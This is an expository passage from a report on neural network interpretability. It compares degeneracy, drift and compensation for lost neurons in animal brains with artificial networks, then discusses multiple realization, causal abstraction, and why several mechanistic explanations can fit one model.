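Neurons in a living brain change on their own, whereas those in the artificial networks above changed only when an experimenter or a training algorithm changed them. Brain neurons replace their ion channels, strengthen or weaken their synapses and sometimes die, while the animal goes on eating, walking and finding its way home. Neuroscientists were asking which changes to neurons leave a computation intact long before researchers deleted neurons from language models.

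### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small neural circuit that moves part of the stomach. Its three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group called AB/PD fires first and silences the other two kinds through inhibitory synapses. When it stops, the LP neuron recovers and fires, followed by the PY neurons, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle.

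Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit to find out how precisely an animal has to tune it. Each circuit had one model neuron of each of the three kinds, chosen from five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs that differed in the strengths of their membrane currents. They gave each of the circuit's seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero up to a value at which the synapse almost completely controls the receiving neuron. They simulated every combination of neurons and synapse strengths.

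About 4 million of them (20%) fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A simulated circuit passed if all 15 of its values were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed.

These circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical output, every conductance that the researchers compared differed by a factor of at least three. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a synapse or a type of ion channel.)

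The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. Half of the strengths tested for it were above 3 nanosiemens, but only 0.1% of the successful circuits had one that strong. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

The details still matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed. Each quantity can vary widely only if others change to compensate, as a and b can in 2a + b = 7. The synapses alone don't determine the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons, and each produces a very different pattern.

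Each neuron did its job in different ways across the successful circuits. The jobs stayed the same, with the pacemaker leading and PY firing last, because the researchers required that order. So the simulations are a good argument against explaining the rhythm by one exact set of conductances, but a weak one against explaining it by neurons.

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (2010) contrasts a boat that has both sails and oars, which is degenerate, with one that has two identical engines. Many biologists reserve the word redundancy for cases like the identical engines, but elsewhere this report also uses it for neurons that differ but contribute to the same effect. The distinction matters when conditions change, because sails and oars fail in different weather, while identical engines may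 well fail together.

Real circuits seem to be degenerate too. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the parameters that matter for this circuit's activity vary two- to sixfold in experiments. Degeneracy doesn't require ion channels, either. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) uses much simpler neurons, of a kind common in artificial recurrent networks. In all of its circuits, the neurons started and ended their bursts in the same order, yet 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

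### Alike until something goes wrong

Two circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may respond differently to stress. Crabs live in water whose temperature varies widely, and warming speeds up all the chemical processes in a neuron, but by different amounts. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, report that over a broad range of temperatures, warming makes the pyloric rhythm faster, but each neuron still fires at the same point in the cycle. At more extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020), it crashes in different ways in different animals.

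A claim that a computation stays "the same" therefore has to state the range of conditions it covers. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026) shows that raising the potassium level around a simulated neuron changes which sets of parameters produce each type of activity, and makes some types disappear. The XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues are a simple artificial parallel, since the two families agree on the task's four inputs but differ on some others.

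The clearest experiment was done on a sea slug, *Tritonia diomedea*, which swims away from danger by repeatedly bending its body. Three types of neuron generate the swimming rhythm. Two of these types, C2 and VSI, have only one cell on each side of the brain, and researchers can identify these cells in every animal. C2 has to excite VSI for the rhythm to occur, and part of this excitation travels through a nerve that connects the two sides.

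In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this nerve. One slug stopped swimming, while another still made five bends, compared with six for a slug given a sham operation. The variation between animals, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose from 0.21 to 0.64. In isolated brains, where the researchers could record from the neurons, VSI's bursts fell from six to two in one animal and from six to five in another.

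The difference came from a second, more local connection between the same two neurons. This connection both excites and inhibits VSI, in proportions that vary from one slug to the next. With the nerve intact, the strength of C2's effect on VSI didn't predict how many bursts the animal produced. After the cut, the amount of local excitation accounted for about half of the variation in the number of bursts (R² = 0.53). That is a correlation, but Sakurai and colleagues also used an electronic device to strengthen or weaken the inhibitory part of the connection in living neurons. Changing the inhibition altered how badly the cut impaired the rhythm but didn't affect the rhythm before the cut.

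So an experimenter who studied only healthy slugs would have had good reason to call the local connection irrelevant. The slug also shows that the same behavior can come from different connections and still depend on particular neurons. Slugs can differ a lot in how C2 excites VSI, but none can swim if C2 doesn't excite it at all.

The paper *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had different parameters but similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own membrane currents.

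### Neurons that change their responses over weeks

The lobsters and slugs differ from one another, but neurons can also change over time within a single animal. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a T-shaped maze until they made almost no mistakes, then followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area the task requires. As *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) recounts, individual neurons gradually changed where in the maze they were most active, although the mice performed as well as before. The researchers also fitted a decoder, a formula that estimates what the mouse is doing from the activity of many neurons. A decoder fitted on one day was less accurate on more distant days.

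Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and they have since reported it in many other areas. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days while mice ran through a figure-eight maze. Neurons kept changing their spatial preferences over days and weeks, but the activity of the whole population had a simple geometry that mirrored the shape of the maze.

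Researchers disagree about how much of this is real drift. The same picture will produce different activity if the mouse is running on Monday and half asleep on Friday, even if its neurons haven't changed. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed large recordings from mice and found that changes in behavioural state accounted for a significant part of the apparent drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling* makes a similar case about how an animal samples a scene. If a mouse looks at different parts of the same picture on different days, its neurons receive different input. Each explanation may account for only part of the drift, and both are easier to apply to experiments where an animal passively watches pictures than to a well-practised task in a maze.

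If some drift is real, the rest of the brain has to keep working despite it. The changes might cancel out in every later readout, meaning that they stay in its null space. If 100 neurons feed two independent readouts, activity can change along 98 of the 100 dimensions without affecting either readout. But random changes wouldn't stay in those 98 dimensions. On average, 2% of the squared change would affect the readouts, and these small errors would accumulate over many days.

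*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) tested this idea on recordings from the parietal cortex. The drift disrupted the readout of the mouse's behaviour much less than random changes would have, but it still made a fixed readout steadily worse. Modest changes to the readout's weights would be enough to compensate for the drift. The brain therefore probably needs both a population that changes mostly in harmless ways and readouts that adjust to the remaining changes.

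Adjusting the readout is easier if a few neurons change a lot than if all of them change a little. Suppose ten neurons each indicate that a mouse is at position 50, and a readout takes their average. If one neuron jumps to 90, the average moves to 54, but the readout can detect that this neuron differs from the other nine and give it less weight. If all ten move to 54, the average is equally wrong and no neuron stands out. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) show that a simple adaptive readout can exploit abrupt jumps in this way. The drift they measured in parietal and visual cortex didn't fit a pattern of many small random steps with a bell-shaped distribution.

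Gallego and colleagues (2020) recorded from the parts of the cortex that control movement in monkeys that made the same reaching movements for up to two years. The recorded neurons changed, but the main patterns of activity they shared stayed much the same once the researchers had aligned the recordings from different days. This fits the idea that the population preserves something that single neurons don't. However, part of the change may come from electrodes picking up different cells. A stable brain would then look unstable, and aligning the recordings would correct a measurement problem rather than one the brain has to solve. The maze experiments are better evidence of change in single neurons because the researchers followed the same cells from day to day.

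*Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) lists three views about what drift is for, if anything: it is an inconvenience that the brain has to correct, it helps the brain keep learning, or it marks when each experience happened.

### Activity that cancels before it reaches the muscles

The activity of neurons can also change a great deal within a second without any visible effect. When a monkey knows where to reach but has to wait for a signal, neurons in its motor cortex are strongly active while its arm stays still. This is puzzling because the same neurons drive the arm when the movement begins.

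Muscles could stay still during preparation because neural activity stays below some threshold until the signal to move. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) found evidence for another explanation, that the changes in activity largely cancel out in the combined signal to the muscles. For example, if a muscle's command is the activity of neuron a minus that of neuron b, the command stays at zero when both rise from 10 to 30 spikes per second. If a then rises to 40 while b falls to 20, the command becomes 20 and the muscle contracts. The researchers call changes that leave the command the same output-null and changes that alter it output-potent.

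This is a null space in a living animal, and it shows that output-null activity can still matter. In the example, the increase from 10 to 30 doesn't affect the muscle, but it does affect another set of neurons that adds a and b instead of subtracting one from the other. The increase can also affect the movement later, because neurons in the motor cortex influence one another and their activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. A researcher who removed the preparatory activity and looked only at the muscles during the wait would miss both effects.

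### What happens when experimenters add spikes

Researchers can directly test how much a single neuron matters by making it fire. London and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in a large neuron of the rat cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, they would cause 784 more, and the disturbance would soon reach much of the area. The researchers concluded that exact patterns of spikes can't be reliable in a cortex this sensitive, and that it probably uses firing rates, which depend much less on any one spike.

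Inhibition limits this spread. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that strong stimulation of one neuron in the upper cortex activates about 2% of nearby excitatory neurons but about 30% of nearby inhibitory ones. Most of these measurements come from anaesthetised animals, and the cortex may respond differently in awake ones.

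A disturbance can also spread without affecting what the animal does, so Dalgleish and colleagues tested behaviour in awake mice. They made neurons light-sensitive in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. A laser could then activate chosen cells while a microscope recorded the others. Twelve mice learned to lick a spout for sugar water whenever they detected the stimulation. They licked in 88% of trials when the laser targeted 200 neurons, and in 11% of trials without stimulation.

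The researchers then targeted groups of 5 to 200 neurons and counted how many responded. On average, slightly under half did. Mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, and their detection improved little beyond about 37. The threshold fell as the mice learned. When the laser activated more neurons, more of the neighbouring neurons fell silent, which kept the balance between activation and suppression within its normal range. Total activity hardly rose, so the mice presumably weren't just detecting an increase in it.

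Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to report electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex and found that they could sometimes detect the stimulation of even a single neuron. This is consistent with the figure of 14, because the threshold on a detection curve can be higher than the smallest number of neurons that has any effect, and the electrical stimulation was strong. Detection also depended on the type of cell and the timing of its spikes.

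Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019) showed that which neurons are stimulated can matter more than how many. In mice that had learned to respond to one visual pattern and not to another, stimulating as few as two neurons could influence the animals' choices if those neurons tended to activate the rest of a group related to the task.

All of these experiments test whether stimulating a few neurons is enough to affect a mouse's behavior, not whether the mouse needs those particular 14 neurons or those two. Another 14 would presumably work as well, because Dalgleish and colleagues chose neurons that clearly contained the light-sensitive protein, regardless of what those neurons normally do. The mice had also spent many sessions learning to notice artificial stimulation, so the result shows how small a signal the brain can learn to use, which may be much smaller than the signals it normally relies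 on.

### How a network can compensate at once

If so few neurons can affect behaviour, how can a brain lose neurons without any obvious effect? Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, propose that the survivors take over immediately, without any change to their synapses. (Barrett later worked with Morcos on deleting neurons from image classifiers.)

Their simplest example has two neurons with firing rates r₁ and r₂, which together represent a signal x. A later part of the brain reads the sum of the two rates. The network tries to make this sum accurate without firing more than it has to, so it minimises

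(x − r₁ − r₂)² + β(r₁² + r₂²),

where β sets the cost of firing. The cost is lowest if the neurons share the work equally, which gives each a rate of x/(2 + β). If neuron 1 dies, the best rate for neuron 2 is x/(1 + β). With x = 300 and β = 0.01, each neuron first fires at about 149 spikes per second, and the sum is 298.5. After the loss, neuron 2 fires at 297. The readout has lost only 1.5, although half of the neurons are gone. Without compensation it would have fallen to 149.

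The neurons produce these rates by responding to each other. The input excites both neurons, and every spike by either one inhibits both, so each neuron's voltage follows the difference between the signal and the current readout. When the difference gets large enough, one of the neurons fires, the readout rises and both voltages fall. If neuron 1 dies, its inhibition disappears, so neuron 2 reaches its threshold and fires twice as often. The network doesn't need to detect the damage, because neuron 2 compensates through the same error correction that both neurons used before.

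The same principle works in larger networks, up to a limit that Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary:

| Simulated network | Neurons removed | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, one signal | 75% of the excitatory neurons, then also 75% of the inhibitory ones | Preserved |
| 32 neurons, two signals | 25%, from one part of the population | Preserved |
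| 32 neurons, two signals | 50%, including all those that can lower the first signal's readout below zero | Negative values of the first signal are lost |
| 32 neurons, two signals | Random neurons | Preserved up to a loss of 70–80% |
| 32 neurons, two signals, at most 80 spikes per second each | Random neurons | Preserved up to a loss of 40–50% |
| 4 neurons, two signals | One | Large errors for the values it represented |

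The third row shows that the effect of losing neurons depends on which ones are lost, as well as how many. Firing rates can't be negative, so if only neurons with positive weights remain, they can't produce a negative readout, even though half of the population survives. Random deletions do less harm because they usually leave a few neurons of every kind. The upper limit on firing rates also matters, because the surviving neurons have to fire more as others are lost, and eventually they reach that limit.

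The compensation also changes what the surviving neurons respond to. In a network whose neurons each prefer a direction, removing those that prefer one range of directions makes neurons with nearby preferences fire more and shifts their preferences towards the missing range. Many descriptions of individual neurons made before the loss would then be wrong, although the population would still represent the same signal. In this model, a neuron's responses depend partly on which other neurons are available.

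The model doesn't yet have strong support as an account of the brain. Barrett and colleagues compared it with recordings from the goldfish eye-movement system, the organs crickets use to sense air currents, and the visual cortex, but they note that there is little data on what neurons do immediately after others are lost. They leave a strict test to future experiments.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found a related kind of error correction in artificial networks that weren't designed for it. They trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another at each time step, to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to track its location by adding up its speed. When the researchers changed the speed for a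 single step, the network's estimate of its location became wrong but recovered by the next step. If they first reduced the connections to their two strongest patterns, the error remained.

The same networks depended heavily on a few neurons. Altering fewer than 2% of a network's neurons shifted its stopping place in a predictable direction. Hawes and Nolan chose these neurons by switching each one off and measuring how much the stopping place moved. When they instead chose neurons by how strongly each one contributed to the population's main patterns of activity, they had to alter more of them to get the same effect. Two neurons with similar activity and similar contributions to the population could differ greatly in their influence on behaviour.

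But the population's main patterns did matter. When the researchers held the two largest patterns at values that normally correspond to the reward zone, the network stopped all along the track. When they held them at values for distant places, it never stopped. Removing a much smaller pattern, which accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity, cut performance on the trials without a cue by 93%. So neither the size of a pattern nor a neuron's share in it was a reliable guide to what the network needed.

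### Which findings apply to artificial networks?

Degeneracy applies to artificial networks with little change. It requires only more adjustable parameters than the behaviour constrains, and artificial networks have far more. As with the lobsters and slugs, unusual inputs or deliberate damage may still reveal differences between two networks that agree on every test prompt.

Some of the biological variation has no counterpart in artificial networks. An artificial neuron has no ion channels, only weights and a nonlinearity, and a programmer can write it in one line of code. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that ion channels mostly support whatever algorithm a brain uses, much as the chemical treatment of silicon supports any program a computer runs. They admit that this is far from proven. If they are right, much of the variation in the pyloric circuit is in how its neurons are built.

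The idea of output-null activity applies directly to artificial networks because it depends only on the readouts. In a transformer, an early layer can do something similar to the monkey's preparation by writing information to the residual stream in a direction that the next layer doesn't read but a much later layer does. An experimenter who checks only the next layer would wrongly conclude that this information is irrelevant.

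Representational drift doesn't occur in a trained network with fixed weights, because the same text always produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The closest parallel is a network that is still in training or is trained further after release. Its neurons and readouts change together, so a decoder fitted to an earlier version may fail on the new one even if the network behaves the same.

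If one extra spike can disturb thousands of others, a brain also has to tolerate small disturbances all the time. Its tolerance of lost neurons may partly be a by-product of this. A language model normally runs without such noise, so it doesn't have to tolerate disturbances unless its training introduces them, as dropout does.

The compensation in the spiking model carries over least well, because it needs a feedback loop. In an MLP layer, all the neurons compute their activations at the same time from the same input, so none of them can adjust when another neuron in the layer is removed. Only later layers can compensate, as in the Hydra effect, and each of them runs only once per token, whereas a spiking network can keep correcting until the error is gone. The recovery boundary applies more generally, since a ReLU layer also can't produce a negative readout if every remaining neuron has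 a positive weight.

Language models do have one loop, because each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. If altering two neurons changes a single word early in an answer, that word will be part of the input at every later step, and the rest of the answer may go in a different direction even after the neurons are back to normal. The model may also recover, for example by correcting a mistake. Most of the experiments on language models described above measured only the next token or scored the model on a fixed text, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

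## If different neurons can do the same job, which explanation is correct?

Lobsters with very different neurons can produce the same stomach rhythm, and a language model can contain separate groups of neurons that each flip the same answer. Philosophers call it multiple realization when different physical arrangements carry out the same function. They have argued since the 1960s about what it means for explanation.

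### Pain, money and corkscrews

In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. If pain were one particular physical state of the brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its brain could be in that same state, which Putnam thought unlikely. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). People can pay each other with coins, cheques or strings of shells, so a law of economics about payments corresponds in physics only to a long list of unrelated events. If Fodor is right, the economic explanation isn't just a rough version of a better physical one.

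For networks, the argument would be that many arrangements of neurons compute the same function, so an explanation of the function shouldn't be about neurons.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that such arguments often describe the function coarsely and the parts finely. Human and octopus hunger count as "the same" only if we ignore how differently the two animals look for food and eat, yet their brains count as "different" because we pay attention to detail. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro add in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that differences between the parts count only if they affect how the job gets done. In an earlier example of Shapiro's, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design aren't multiple realizations, because they pull the cork in the same way, but a corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew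 with two are.

Both objections apply to networks. Reordering neurons along with their weights, or rescaling them, is like replacing steel with aluminium, so it doesn't count as a new realization. The two families of XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues found do the same job only if we ignore every input except the four that define XOR. To get beyond such cases, we need to describe the job exactly and have a rule for deciding whether a network does it in a given way.

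### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose such a rule. They treat both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables that affect one another. A map translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The network carries out the algorithm if two procedures always agree:

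1. Change the network's activations, run the rest of the network, and translate the result.
2. Translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the rest of the algorithm.

This relation is called causal abstraction. It requires the network to produce the same outputs as the algorithm and to respond to changes in its internal values as the algorithm would.

Suppose an algorithm adds three positive numbers by computing S = x + y and then S + z. Two small networks of ReLU neurons do the same addition. The "separate" network has neurons x, y and z and adds them up. The "mixed" network has neurons x + 2y, 2x + y and z. It divides the sum of the first two by 3 and adds the third. S is therefore the sum of the first two neurons in the separate network, and a third of the sum of the first two neurons in the mixed network.

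To test this, we run each network on (3, 1, 2) and replace the activations of its first two neurons with those from (2, 6, 4). In the algorithm, this means changing S from 4 to 8:

| | Algorithm | Separate network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | S = 4, total 6 | (3, 1, 2), total 6 | (5, 7, 2), total 6 |
| After the swap | S = 8, total 10 | (2, 6, 2), total 10 | (14, 10, 2), total 10 |

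The results match for this pair of inputs and would match for any other, so the two networks carry out the same algorithm with different neurons. An explanation that mentions only S fits both networks, but we can't use it to predict the effect of zeroing the first neuron. Doing so lowers the total by 3 in the separate network and by 5/3 in the mixed one.

The map is usually many-to-one. In the separate network, (3, 1) and (2, 2) both represent S = 4. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the term "fibre" for the set of all states that map to the same value. Moving within a fibre changes the neurons but not the variable, much like a change in the null space, except that a fibre doesn't have to be flat. Geiger and colleagues build a network that checks whether two binary inputs are the same, using the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are 0 if the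 inputs match. If the inputs differ, the neurons are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), both of which represent "different". Later layers give the two neurons equal weights, so swapping these states doesn't change the answer.

Real systems may fit an algorithm only approximately. Lynch represents each abstract neuron by many unreliable copies, then compares this unreliable network with two reliable ones. The first has the original firing thresholds and shows when the surviving copies are certain to fire. The second has lower thresholds and shows when they are certain to stay silent. In the remaining cases, the abstract description doesn't determine whether they fire.

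### How many explanations fit one network?

The separate network also fits a second algorithm, which computes y + z first and then adds x. If we copy the values of its last two neurons from the run on (2, 6, 4) into the run on (3, 1, 2), the total is 13, as that algorithm predicts. A third algorithm that starts with x + z fits too, so one network can fit several algorithms.

The mixed network doesn't fit the second algorithm neuron by neuron, because no choice of neurons to copy gives 13. But if the map may combine neurons, we can recover y as (2 × first neuron − second neuron)/3, and x in a similar way. To change y to 6 and keep x at 3, we set the first two neurons to 15 and 12. With z at 4, the total is 13. Whether the mixed network carries out the second algorithm depends on which maps we allow.

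Swaps can sometimes eliminate a rival explanation. Suppose a network computes XOR with two neurons, u = ReLU(a + b) and w = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1), and answers "yes" if 3u − 2w is above 0.5:

| Inputs that are on | u | w | 3u − 2w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two explanations fit every ordinary run of this network, which answers "yes" if at least one input is on but not both. In the first, u detects "at least one is on" (any value above 0) and w detects "both are on" (the value 3). In the second, the roles are reversed. We can test them by copying u = 2 from the run with both inputs on into a run with one input on. If u detected "both", the answer should become "no". But 3u − 2w is now 4, so the answer is still "yes", which rules out the second explanation. The first also correctly predicts the result of every other swap in this network.

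Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this kind of evidence leaves only one explanation in trained networks. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, and searched them in two ways. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

In the first search, the researchers looked for circuits (subsets of the neurons and connections) that computed XOR perfectly after everything else was removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

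The second search began with algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. An algorithm passed only if every swap changed the network's answer as the algorithm predicted. Within the search's depth limit, there are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation. The search tested only two of these on this network and found 159 perfect matches in total, with each algorithm fitting in several places.

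As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm search, and none did in the circuit search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity for alternatives, but the number did not clearly fall further after four gates.

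These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they share nearly all their parts. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard the three orders of addition are incompatible, yet all three are true of the separate network, which adds everything at once. The two readings of u and w do conflict, because they predict different results for the same swap.

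We don't know how the counts would grow in a language model, where nobody can search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues studied a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier part of the network, so the whole network has at least that many working circuits. Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that structurally different circuits in a language model can each reproduce the model's behaviour on the same task.

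### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Modular addition is the best-studied case in which researchers disagreed about whether different networks use the same algorithm. It works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recount the history of the dispute in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

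Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers place each number on a circle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. These angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues then found that different training settings could produce another method, which they named "pizza" to contrast it with the first, the "clock". A pizza network averages the positions of the two points. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. Some networks contained both methods.

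The two methods differ in more than their wiring. Since 2 and 8 are at opposite points of the clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network therefore can't get the answer from that circle, but a clock network can. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is half as far from the centre as the numbers themselves. The strength of a pizza network's signal thus depends on the gap between the two numbers, and an experimenter can measure this dependence. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this is a real case of multiple realization, like corkscrews with different levers.

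Researchers also disagreed about how networks combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. One team had proposed that networks use the same algorithm for this task as for modular addition. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit. Networks seemed to have no common solution even for closely related problems.

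McCracken and colleagues argue that they do, at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about reconstructing a number from its remainders. For example, say a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

The networks do something similar with waves instead of exact remainders. Suppose the task is addition modulo 67, and a neuron's weights follow the wave cos(2π × 11k/67), which goes through 11 cycles as k runs from 0 to 67. The wave's value is 1 at k = 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, but only 0.51 at 1. The neuron therefore responds in almost the same way to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Waves of other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer scores highly on all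 of them.

They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.5 points ahead of every other, where each frequency contributes at most 1 point. The number of frequencies also grew logarithmically in trained clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary multilayer networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs instead use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus.

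The theory assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, and McCracken and colleagues report that trained neurons come close to this. Their algorithm is a template, which they compare to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The template doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish clocks from pizzas. It is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will use, but predicting which pairs of numbers give a weak signal requires knowing whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

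### Can any network match any algorithm?

A shared algorithm is informative only if some networks don't fit it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible transformation of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
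- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some setting of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The argument is roughly that every input produces distinct activations in a layer, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable, and report its value as if the layer had stored it. When an experimenter changes that value, the map can translate the change back into activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The swap test then succeeds because the map, rather than the network, computes the variable.

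Most of the assumptions are mild. The second seems to hold well in practice, although rounding in computers could make two traces identical. The last one matters less than it seems, because Sutter and colleagues also got good matches from networks that couldn't do the task. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm perfectly predicted the results of swaps even in untrained models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

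The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms, one of which copied the first object before computing the answer. Even with their flexible maps, that algorithm predicted the results of swaps correctly only about half the time. The researchers think a larger map would have succeeded.

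### Restricting the map

Allowing only simple maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. The strictest rule would assign whole neurons to variables and forbid mixing them. This prevents the map from doing much computation of its own, but Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches under such a rule. The rule can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, but rotating the axes of a hidden layer produced a match.

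Many researchers therefore allow rotations or other linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as we would expect if the test detects something learned. But linear maps will miss anything a network stores nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

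Linear maps can also make a neuron seem to have an effect it doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron, g, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no outgoing weights. Another direction, n, makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for both. A legitimate linear map can describe the same state using g and r = n − 2g. For "the man", r is 1. If an experimenter keeps r at 1 and copies g = +1 from the sentence about a woman, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the verb becomes plural. The experiment seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, even though g has no effect on anything in the model.

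They found the same pattern in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a more worrying case because the false explanation is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the residual stream that seemed to hold this carried 1. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well.

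But when they removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had stored the carried 1 only there, it should have failed on sums that need carrying. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have compensated for the loss. Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. One direction separated sums with and without a carry, but a perpendicular direction changed the answer. They could also train a similar map that used the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a 1 never does.

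Another reply is to require that the map work on cases it wasn't fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible map to sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, it did badly. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding where the model represents the recipient. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that we should decide which maps to accept by looking at generalisation and prediction. This is a better test than simplicity alone, but its strength depends on how different the new cases are. The flexible maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in random models.

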